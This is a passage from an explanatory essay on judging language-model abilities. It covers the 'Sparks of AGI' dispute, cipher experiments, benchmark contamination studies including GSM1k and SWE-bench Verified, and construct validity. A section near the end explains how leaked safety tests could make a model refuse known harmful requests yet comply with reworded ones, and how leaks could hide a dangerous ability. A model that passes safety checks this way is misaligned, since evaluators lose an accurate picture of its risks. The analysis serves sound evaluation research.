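The commercial interest matters more here than it would for an experiment that others could repeat, because readers had to take so much on trust. It does not make the result false, though, and Bubeck's surprise seems to have been sincere. He had expected pattern matching, and he spoke of worry as well as excitement. Critics also see a commercial motive when companies warn of danger. Marcus doubted that GPT-4 was close to AGI, but he argued that systems this unreliable and secret still posed serious risks, and that if the companies would not open them to scrutiny, people should consider shutting the projects down.

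He objected to the claim itself because nobody could refute it. If GPT-4 is an early and incomplete AGI, he asked, why not a pocket calculator, or Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s? The comparison is unfair, since a calculator cannot write a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, as GPT-4 did when Bubeck asked for one. But the paper gave no measure of how much a system must do to count as a spark of AGI, or of how far a spark is from AGI itself. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, was more measured, saying in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims".

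Bubeck was more precise in the podcast than in the paper's title. He accepted his interviewer's distinction between general intelligence in lower case and AGI in capitals. He thought GPT-4 had the first but not the second, because it lacked memory and could not easily learn new concepts. He also gave a testable criterion that would settle the matter for him and that GPT-4 did not meet: discovering new knowledge, for instance by proving a theorem that no human knew how to prove.

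### The 1994 editorial

The paper's definition of intelligence caused a separate dispute. Bender traced the citation to a December 1994 Wall Street Journal editorial by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. Gottfredson wrote it in defence of *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that attributed differences in intelligence between racial groups largely to genetics. The editorial states that every group includes people at every IQ level, but also that Jews and East Asians score somewhat higher on average than white people, and Black and Hispanic people somewhat lower. It denies that the tests are biased against Black Americans. On the podcast in April 2023, Bender read out the sentence in which the "Sparks" paper introduced the editorial as an attempt to capture the essence of intelligence. The sentence did not mention the editorial's claims about race or its defence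 of *The Bell Curve*.

Bender and Hanna (2025), in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their book *The AI Con*, report that they told Bubeck about the editorial's contents and credit him for what followed, when he and his co-authors quickly removed the citation and the definition. In a December 2025 episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they said the Microsoft team seemed to have taken the definition without reading the editorial's second page. The deletion did not affect the results, because none of the demonstrations depended on IQ or race. But it left a paper about general intelligence without a sourced definition of it, which strengthens Marcus's complaint.

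Bender and Hanna drew a much larger conclusion, that the search for general intelligence in machines or people is racist and ableist at its core. They apply it to later definitions of AGI too. Part of their argument rests on real history. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that scholars have long criticised measures of general intelligence as racist and ableist. It also argues that the concept can never be purely descriptive, because calling a behaviour intelligent partly means calling it desirable. But a bad history does not by itself make a concept useless, and a person could study the range of a machine's abilities without believing anything about human groups.

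Their stronger argument is that intelligence may not be a single quantity on which people can be ranked, let alone people and machines together. Psychologists who believe in such a quantity do so because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting that work. Had the Microsoft team consulted it, they might have seen that their own findings were hard to place on a single scale made for people, since the system they tested passed Amazon's interview but could not reliably add two numbers.

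### Embers of autoregression

Six months after the "Sparks" paper, McCoy, Yao and colleagues at Princeton University answered it with experiments in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They argued that tests designed for people will mostly find abilities that models share with people and miss weaknesses peculiar to models. To find those weaknesses, they proposed starting from what a language model learned to do, which is to predict the next word of internet text. They expected a model to do worse when a task or its correct answer was rare in that text, even if the rarity did not make the task itself harder.

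Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding a message means moving every letter back by the same amount, and the procedure is the same for any shift and any message. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers, but they hardly ever use a shift of 12.

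GPT-4 correctly decoded one rot-13 message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the researchers encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English and roughly resembles the original in form, whereas a person who made a decoding mistake would be more likely to get a few letters wrong.

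To measure the effect of the answer's probability, the team took 100 ordinary sentences from a news service. They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled most of the words to make the sentences even less likely. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
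|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | Answer is a likely sentence | 51% | Answer is an unlikely string of words | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | Answer is a likely sentence | 97% | Answer is an unlikely string of words | 53% |
| Encode a message in rot-13 | Message is a likely sentence | 21% | Message is an unlikely string of words | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Common version of the rules | 42% | Rare version of the rules | 23% |

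The same thing happened with arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. Poor spelling does not explain the errors with letters, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the input is proportional to two things multiplied together:

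P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

If a model could decode the cipher perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would not matter. But suppose its decoding is imperfect, and the first term is only nine times as high for the correct, odd sentence as for a wrong, ordinary one. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common in text, the model will favour the wrong answer by about 11 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave as if it made this calculation, not that it actually does so.

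They also claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, not that a model cannot do them. They used simple prompts and the public GPT-4 of June 2023, and they acknowledged that the "Sparks" paper had itself discussed the limits of predicting the next word. Their experiments don't settle whether GPT-4 showed sparks of general intelligence, but they undermine the inference from success on one example to a general skill. GPT-4 could decode a rot-13 sentence, for example, but mostly could not decode other shift ciphers.

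### What later models did with the ciphers

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, was a good test of the explanation because its training went beyond predicting the next word. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that an early release, o1-preview, did far better than older models, especially on rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words as well as from the first, with accuracies of 99.9% and 100%. On shift ciphers, however, its accuracy still fell from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. It also wrote more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable. Yao had joined OpenAI by then, though the project predated the move.

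*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of a model still favoring a real English word over the correct answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's training in reasoning, had to decode the nonsense words "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo". *CipherBank* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and the other models tested often failed on harder ciphers, such as one in which the shift changes from letter to letter. They had particular trouble with names, which are difficult to guess from context.

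These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and scores generally rose with newer models. A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher perfectly, and McCoy and colleagues suggested letting models run such code. The weakness hardly matters to users whose models can do that, but it still gives researchers evidence of how a model reaches an answer without tools.

### The claim in 2023 and the progress since

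The Microsoft team's method was good enough to show that GPT-4 could do a surprisingly wide range of things, some of which it was unlikely to have copied. Few critics denied this, and it was an important finding. But the method could not show that GPT-4 had general intelligence. That would have required success rates, repeatable tests, and some evidence that doing well on the team's tasks predicted doing well on different ones. *Embers of Autoregression* later showed that such predictions often failed. The pause letter cited the Microsoft paper as evidence of general ability, but the paper gave only weak support for that claim.

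Later results support Bubeck's view of where the technology was going. GPT-4's proof of the original Olympiad problem was wrong in 2023. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in that year's Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Later models also proved previously unproved theorems, which was Bubeck's test for new knowledge.

Bubeck, who had moved to OpenAI, and McCoy had debated a related question in December 2024. The motion in the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024) was that then-current scaling methods were enough to produce the new proof techniques required for major open conjectures such as P ≠ NP. That conjecture is still open, and the Olympiad results do not decide the motion, since contest problems can be solved with known techniques and developers had since changed their training methods. But the contest problems were new, and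 the results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only rearrange text from their training data.

Critics who relied on lists of failures have fared worse than those who questioned the method. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts how Marcus published problems that GPT-2 got wrong in 2020 and how GPT-3 solved most of them two years later. He then compiled 15 that defeated GPT-3, and GPT-4 solved most of those. The post also complains that he based a later verdict on the free version of ChatGPT, which was weaker than the version the public could buy. The Microsoft team had the opposite problem, because they generalised from a stronger model than the public could use. Marcus still doubts the approach, and in December 2025 he told Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) that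 large language models were useful but would probably never deliver the revolution that developers had promised.

The successes of later models are not evidence about GPT-4, which could not prove new theorems, as Bubeck said at the time, and was trained differently from its successors. In March 2023, anyone deciding how seriously to take GPT-4 had only the paper's demonstrations to go on, and these were not enough to tell whether the model had a general ability or many separate and uneven skills.

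## Test questions leaked into training data

The Microsoft team avoided benchmarks partly because GPT-4 might have seen the questions during training. Others soon found signs that it had. In March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, the engineer Horace He tested it on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and it solved all ten problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the older problems would be about 1 in 185,000.

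In tests reported in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy contest problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted after 12 September. Any gradual increase in difficulty over the years is unlikely to explain such a sharp drop within a week. When they entered a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the right contest, with the round number off by one, even though it had no internet access.

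OpenAI's published Codeforces result was not inflated, because the company tested GPT-4 on recent problems, on which it did very poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor worried more about the professional exams OpenAI had publicised, because they knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date.

### How a test gets into the training data

Companies collect much of their training text from the web, where people post benchmark files and old examinations. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had reported its ZebraLogic score and have since fixed the error.

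A copied question raises a score only if the model retains something useful from it. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share c of the questions and gets a share a of the others right through ability. Then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

If a fifth of the questions have leaked and a model answers all of those correctly, a model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 52%, while one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 92%. The same leak therefore raises a weak model's score far more than a strong one's.

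A model can also learn the answer to a test question from training data that doesn't contain the question. Benchmarks built from open-source software are especially vulnerable, because programmers publish their fixes and describe them in release notes. A filter that searches the training data for the wording of the question will miss these fixes and notes.

Paraphrases and near-duplicates teach a model a method more than a particular answer. Programming exercises about flattening a nested list, for example, exist in many versions, and a model trained on them will do well when a benchmark includes another. Its score fairly measures whether it can write common functions, but exaggerates how well it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

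Developers increasingly train models on exercises that other models have written. If the model that wrote them had memorised a benchmark, its exercises may contain the benchmark's methods in new words. This may have happened with Math-Shepherd, a small mathematics model that scored 7 points lower on new school problems than on a public benchmark, although it assigned a fairly low probability to the benchmark's text. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) suspected, but did not test, that its training on machine-written solutions had leaked the correct reasoning without the questions.

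Some developers train models on material that resembles a benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. Either practice can raise the score even if no test questions leaked. The higher score is sometimes more accurate, for example when a model already knew the material but had to learn to reply with one of the four multiple-choice options. The score is inflated if the gain disappears when the same skill is tested in another format.

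### Filters that look for matching text

The usual check for leaked questions looks for identical strings of characters in the test and the training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. AI Snake Oil called this method brittle because it would miss a question with the names and numbers changed. If the training data contained "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends", for example, the filter would miss "Ana sends 4-page letters to 3 cousins", even though both involve the same kind of arithmetic.

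OpenAI then rescored GPT-4 without the contaminated questions, but the new scores are hard to interpret. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, 39% of the questions were in GPT-4's training data, and its score rose from 163 to 167 without them. The leak may not have helped, or the removed questions may have been the hardest, as The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* points out. It adds that no person has ever taken the remaining 61% of an LSAT as an exam. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Zhe and Sakuma, 2026) describes a way to keep the whole test and suppress memorised answers while the model runs. Most such methods also make the model worse on clean questions, though the paper reports little loss with its own.

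Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much the filters miss. They defined a *semantic duplicate* as a training example that differs in wording from a test question but would teach a model enough to solve it. They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo's training text for passages close in meaning to each question, then used Google's Gemini models to judge the closest matches. They found semantic duplicates for 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked and for every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

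The 76% figure depends on the accuracy of the judge, which wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs when checked against the researchers' own labels. At that rate, 100 candidates for one question would produce about five false matches, so nearly every question would appear contaminated. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the matches to reduce this risk. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the close matches were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could explain.

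### What paraphrases do to a score

To see whether such duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues divided each of three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 further on copies or rewritten versions of one half. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR consists of reasoning problems about short stories, such as murder mysteries. For the rewritten questions, the table shows results for the version that raised scores most on the half used in training.

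| Benchmark | Accuracy before | After exact copies: trained half / other half | After rewritten questions: trained half / other half | Related benchmark, before and after rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |

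Exact copies of MBPP questions helped mainly with those same questions, as expected from memorisation. Rewritten questions helped with both halves of MBPP and with the related benchmark, which looks like ordinary learning. On MuSR, scores on both halves rose by about 20 points, while scores on the related benchmark hardly improved. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the model improved on the benchmark but not in the wider skill. The evidence that the wider skill didn't improve is weak, because Olmo was close to guessing on the related benchmark and might not have shown a modest improvement. The training examples also included worked answers from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo may have gained from imitating them.

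In a further experiment with a more realistic amount of contamination, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the benchmark. By the end of training, Olmo and two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* half than the same models trained without the rewritten questions. For Olmo, part of the difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

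The gain on the other half matters for detection because removing every leaked question from a test would not eliminate it. But a student who improves by practising on similar problems has also learned something, and Spiesberger and colleagues call benchmark gains "confounded" rather than illusory.

### Signs of exposure in a model's output

Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders look for evidence in what a model produces. They can give it the start of a test question, or only the question's number, and see whether it supplies the rest. If it reproduces an unusual passage word for word, it has almost certainly seen that passage, though a prompt with too many hints may help it guess. If it does not, it may still have seen the passage, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Even a perfect recitation does not show how much the exposure raised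 the model's test score.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, developed a method at Nvidia that does not require recitation. They call it CoDeC, for Contamination Detection via Context. An example from an unfamiliar test usually helps a model predict the text of the next question, because it shows the style and subject. A model that has already absorbed the test gains little from the example, which may even disrupt its memory. CoDeC works in three steps:

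1. For each question, measure the average log-probability that the model gives to the question's own tokens.
2. Put another question from the same test in front of it and measure again.
3. Count the share of questions for which the probability fell.

If a model's confidence fell on 850 of 1,000 questions, its CoDeC score would be 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign.

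The researchers tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data is public. A dataset from a model's training data scored higher than an unseen one in 99.9% of comparisons, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods. The seen datasets were largely parts of big text collections, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news, so differences between kinds of text may have made the two easier to tell apart. In a second experiment that avoids this objection, the researchers trained four models further on datasets of both kinds, and the score rose above 90% every time.

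CoDeC needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. A very varied dataset can score as high as 60% without any leak, so Zawalski and colleagues advise comparing several models on the same test. When they trained a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions the model had never seen. A high score can therefore mean that the questions leaked or that the developer trained the model on similar material. The researchers applied the method to more than 40 recent models and found that most had CoDeC scores well below the warning level on common benchmarks, and that the largest models generally scored very low.

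### Comparing problems from before and after the cutoff

Horace He's test suggested a way to check for leaks without access to the training data or the model's probabilities, by comparing accuracy on problems written before and after the training data ended. The model cannot have seen the later problems, so lower accuracy on them suggests that earlier ones leaked. Huang, Lin and colleagues also examined GPT-4's Codeforces results by release date in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* reports the same contrast between contests before and after September 2021.

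A model may do worse on problems published after its training cutoff because those problems are harder. To test for this, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, counted how often 6,738 Codeforces problems from before GPT-4's cutoff and 1,378 from after it appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After adjusting for difficulty, they found that each one-unit rise in the logarithm of that count went with 4.5% higher odds of GPT-4 passing a test case on older problems. They found no association on newer problems, with a margin of error of only about 1.4% either way. A general rise in difficulty would not explain why the association disappeared after the cutoff.

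GPT-4 still did better on easier problems than on harder ones after the cutoff, so it was not relying on memorization alone. Roberts and colleagues also warn that some unmeasured factor may affect both how often people copy a problem and how well a model solves it. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on a little material from after the official cutoff, which makes it harder to separate problems the model could have seen from those it could not.

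Later work found similar drops in other models. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems with release dates. GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores each dropped at the model's own training cutoff but not at the cutoffs of other models. If harder problems had caused the drops, both models would have been affected at the same dates. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of later ones. Its success rate in Scala fell by a similar proportion, from 35.8% to 21.6%, while its results in OCaml and Haskell, which are rare in training data, stayed about the same. This pattern fits a leak, although the scores in OCaml and Haskell were already low and had less room to fall.

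The absence of a fall in accuracy is much weaker evidence. For *Test of Time* (2025; published by the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026), Zhang, Dev and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers. They tested eight models on these questions. The papers covered 26 months, including at least six months on either side of each model's cutoff. Accuracy averaged 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the cutoff. When the researchers instead blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection, three models did worse on the later abstracts, by only 0.7 to 2.3 points. On a similar set of abstracts, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points.

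They then asked o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on later problems in the original wording, but showed no clear drop after the rewrite. Rewriting questions about dated news events reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

The team looked for a cause using 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer to each question. The source paper ranked as the most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. A model may therefore show no advantage on rewritten questions about a document it was trained on, because the new wording does not prompt the model to recall the document.

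Some findings in *Test of Time* are awkward for anyone citing it against contamination claims. If rewording problems removes a model's advantage on older ones, that advantage probably came from remembering the wording, which the before-and-after method was supposed to detect. The paper's warning applies mainly to developers who declare a benchmark clean because scores do not fall on newer problems. A fall on the fill-in-the-blank questions, however, measures missing knowledge more than inflated skill, since nobody can be expected to know the missing words in a paper they have not read.

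### A twin for a school mathematics test

A researcher with enough money can write a new test of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and their colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems on which Du's models had shown a threshold. For the new test, GSM1k, people wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. The team kept 1,205 of them after checking the answers and matching their sizes to those in GSM8K. It paid the writers and checkers about $180,000.

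Three checks suggested that the new test was no harder than GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained before GSM8K was released did about equally well on both tests.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
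|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The falls of 6 to 8 points are too large to be due to chance, but the changes for GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude are not clearly different from zero. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to lose more on the new test. The correlation was only 0.36, however, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that leaked questions were probably not the whole explanation. The Llemma models lost almost nothing, even though they gave the GSM8K text a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

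The best models may have done equally well on both tests because their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. The Scale AI team thought the second explanation more likely, since Mistral Large was the only model from the French company Mistral without signs of inflated scores, and Mistral was unlikely to have protected only its largest model. The earlier formula also supports this explanation, because a model that can solve 92% of new problems gains little from a leak, even if it remembers a fifth of the old ones.

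If a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar school problems, its scores on the original test and a closely matched new one will both rise, and the small gap between them won't reveal the training. GSM1k is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve new problems of this type, but weaker evidence about problems of another type. A new test also stays secret only until someone uses it. To test commercial models, Scale AI had to send its questions to the companies that run them, so it held back a small set in case the others leaked.

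### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on real software bugs. A model receives a description of a bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix. Hidden tests check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

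In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark. One hidden test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug description never mentioned, so a working fix that used a different name would fail.

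Faulty tests lower scores, but they also give contaminated models an advantage, because a model that has seen the original repair may know a name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required an option called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct guess that the option was added around version 4.1 of Django, the software being repaired.

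Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A leak of plausible size could therefore explain differences between the leading models' scores. This does not prove that memorization caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks and a capable model can sometimes guess what a test requires.

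OpenAI also had GPT-5 try to draw memorised details out of three models, using up to 15 turns of conversation for each task. The published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's number and reproduced the bug description and the repair, including line numbers. It had almost certainly seen both.
- GPT-5.2 received a hint that nearly gave the repair away, but added a check on the password that the hint had not mentioned.
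- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted lines that the repair had deleted. Those lines were in the public code beforehand, so they show that Opus had seen the project but not necessarily the repair.

OpenAI concluded that all the leading models it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. It did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce from memory, or an estimate of how many points this training had added to the models' scores.

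### A lower score on a harder test

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Leading models at first solved only 23.3% of Pro's 731 public tasks, over 50 points below the best scores on Verified. Contamination doesn't explain the whole gap, because Pro's tasks were chosen to be longer and more realistic, which would have lowered scores even without any leak. A gap between two tests measures inflation only if the tests are equally difficult, which is why the GSM1k team spent so much effort matching the difficulty of the original test.

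Eight months later, leading models solved 80.3% of the same tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, describes an audit that found faults in about 30% of Pro's tasks. If every faulty task had rejected correct work, no model could have scored much above 70% without guessing or remembering the hidden requirements. But some faults let incomplete repairs pass. OpenAI's earlier search had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. Better models probably account for much of the rise, but the score alone cannot show how much. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new tests that experienced programmers write from scratch.

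### From an inflated score to a missing ability

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that examination results gave no evidence that language models were acquiring in-depth reasoning. That is a claim about the evidence, and it is easy to turn it into the much stronger claim that the ability is absent. The argument then runs:

1. Test questions leaked into the training data.
2. The model's score is therefore higher than it would otherwise have been.
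3. The model therefore lacks the ability that the test was supposed to measure.

The second step often holds, though it failed for the Llemma models. The third step does not follow from the second. Phi-2 had one of the more inflated scores on GSM8K, yet it solved just over half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. A researcher can conclude that a model lacks an ability only if it fails new questions of suitable difficulty on tests that accept correct answers.

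GPT-4's results on recent Codeforces problems met that standard fairly well. They justified doubts about its ability to solve new contest problems in 2023, but not about its programming in general. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" had reported that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on 100 problems that LeetCode, a site for practising job interviews, posted after the model's pre-training. Some of those problems may have circulated earlier, but it is just as plausible that GPT-4 did better on them because they were easier than the Codeforces problems.

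Later models overcame this weakness. OpenAI's o1 reached the 89th percentile in simulated Codeforces contests in 2024. LiveCodeBench Pro collects problems as contests begin, before anyone has posted a solution. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* reports that o4-mini earned a contest rating of 1793 on this benchmark with one attempt per problem, and 2334 with ten. New mathematical proofs are even stronger evidence because there was no existing answer to leak into the training data.

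Contamination is a more serious objection to claims about the *pace* of progress. Leaks distort the trend if they raise newer models' scores more than older models' scores. Training datasets have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, and Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that they contain more and more material that resembles the tests. If so, some of the growth in scores on old public benchmarks comes from the data rather than broader ability. Measuring that share would require giving old and new models the same fresh test, as Scale AI did for one year's models and one school subject.

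### Why leaks can distort safety tests both ways

The same errors matter more when a company uses a score to decide which precautions a model needs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says the company built the benchmark as part of its safety framework, in which the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key component of the "Medium" level of autonomy risk. A model that had memorised the repairs could appear more capable of acting alone than it was. The company might then restrict a harmless product or issue a warning that later proves wrong, which would make people less likely to believe its next warning.

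Contamination can also hide a dangerous new ability. Suppose an older model scores 90% on a test of hazardous laboratory knowledge because the answers leaked, and its successor scores 90% because it can work them out. The developer would see no change in the score, although only the successor could help with a problem that was not on the test. A developer who knew about the leak might still miss the difference by dismissing the successor's score as more memorisation.

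Leaking a test of safe behaviour into training data makes a model look less dangerous. A model trained on the test's harmful requests and the approved refusals may refuse those requests but comply when they are reworded. A developer could check for this by rewriting the requests, much as *Test of Time* rewrote programming problems.

Keeping safety tests secret reduces the chance of a leak but makes the results harder to check. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2023 that reliance on private benchmarks could erode transparency. If a company reports that its model passed a secret test, outsiders cannot check the test for faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified after 18 months of public use.

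## What would show progress toward AGI

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if none of its questions have leaked. Emily Bender made this criticism of the "Sparks" paper when she said it lacked construct validity, a term from psychology. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's conscientiousness or a model's ability to reason.

Nobody can check a test of such a quality against a ruler, so researchers look for indirect evidence that it measures the right thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds. The questions should cover every important part of the ability. Scores should agree with other tests of the same ability, and agree less with tests of different ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses the requirements about agreement with a simple model, which for one ability comes to

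score = loading × ability + error

A test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on the ability. If two maths benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and their errors are unrelated, their standardised scores should correlate at 0.72, the product of the loadings. If a reading benchmark correlates with them just as strongly, all three may reflect something broader, such as how much training each model received.

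### The bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated US bar exam. Tech Brew (2024) reports that a separate paper put GPT-4's score at 297, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the Uniform Bar Exam.

A percentile depends on who else took the test. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced GPT-4's 90th-percentile figure to score conversions from the February sitting in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and these repeat candidates score well below the usual candidate. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time candidates, and at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays among people who passed. In a talk quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT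 research suggests*, he said that people who passed were the right group for comparing GPT-4 with actual lawyers.

Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice result but found problems in the grading of the essays, which cast doubt on the reported essay score. Sounder grading and a better comparison group would fix the percentile, but they would not answer Bender's objection, which would apply even if GPT-4 had beaten every candidate. Like the job interviews that GPT-4 passed, the exam does not test things that examiners can assume of a person but could not safely assume of GPT-4, such as remembering a client the next week or not inventing a court case. GPT-4 also ranked lower on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice questions are, and this is a reason to doubt that its overall score would predict how well it does legal work.

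### A collapse on longer puzzles

Tests that models fail also need construct validity. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), which drew wide attention, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles they could make harder one piece at a time. They compared each reasoning model with a similar model that answers directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On easy puzzles the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On harder puzzles the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both fell to zero, and the researchers concluded that the reasoning models had "the same fundamental limitations" as the direct models and only reached them later, as the puzzles got harder.

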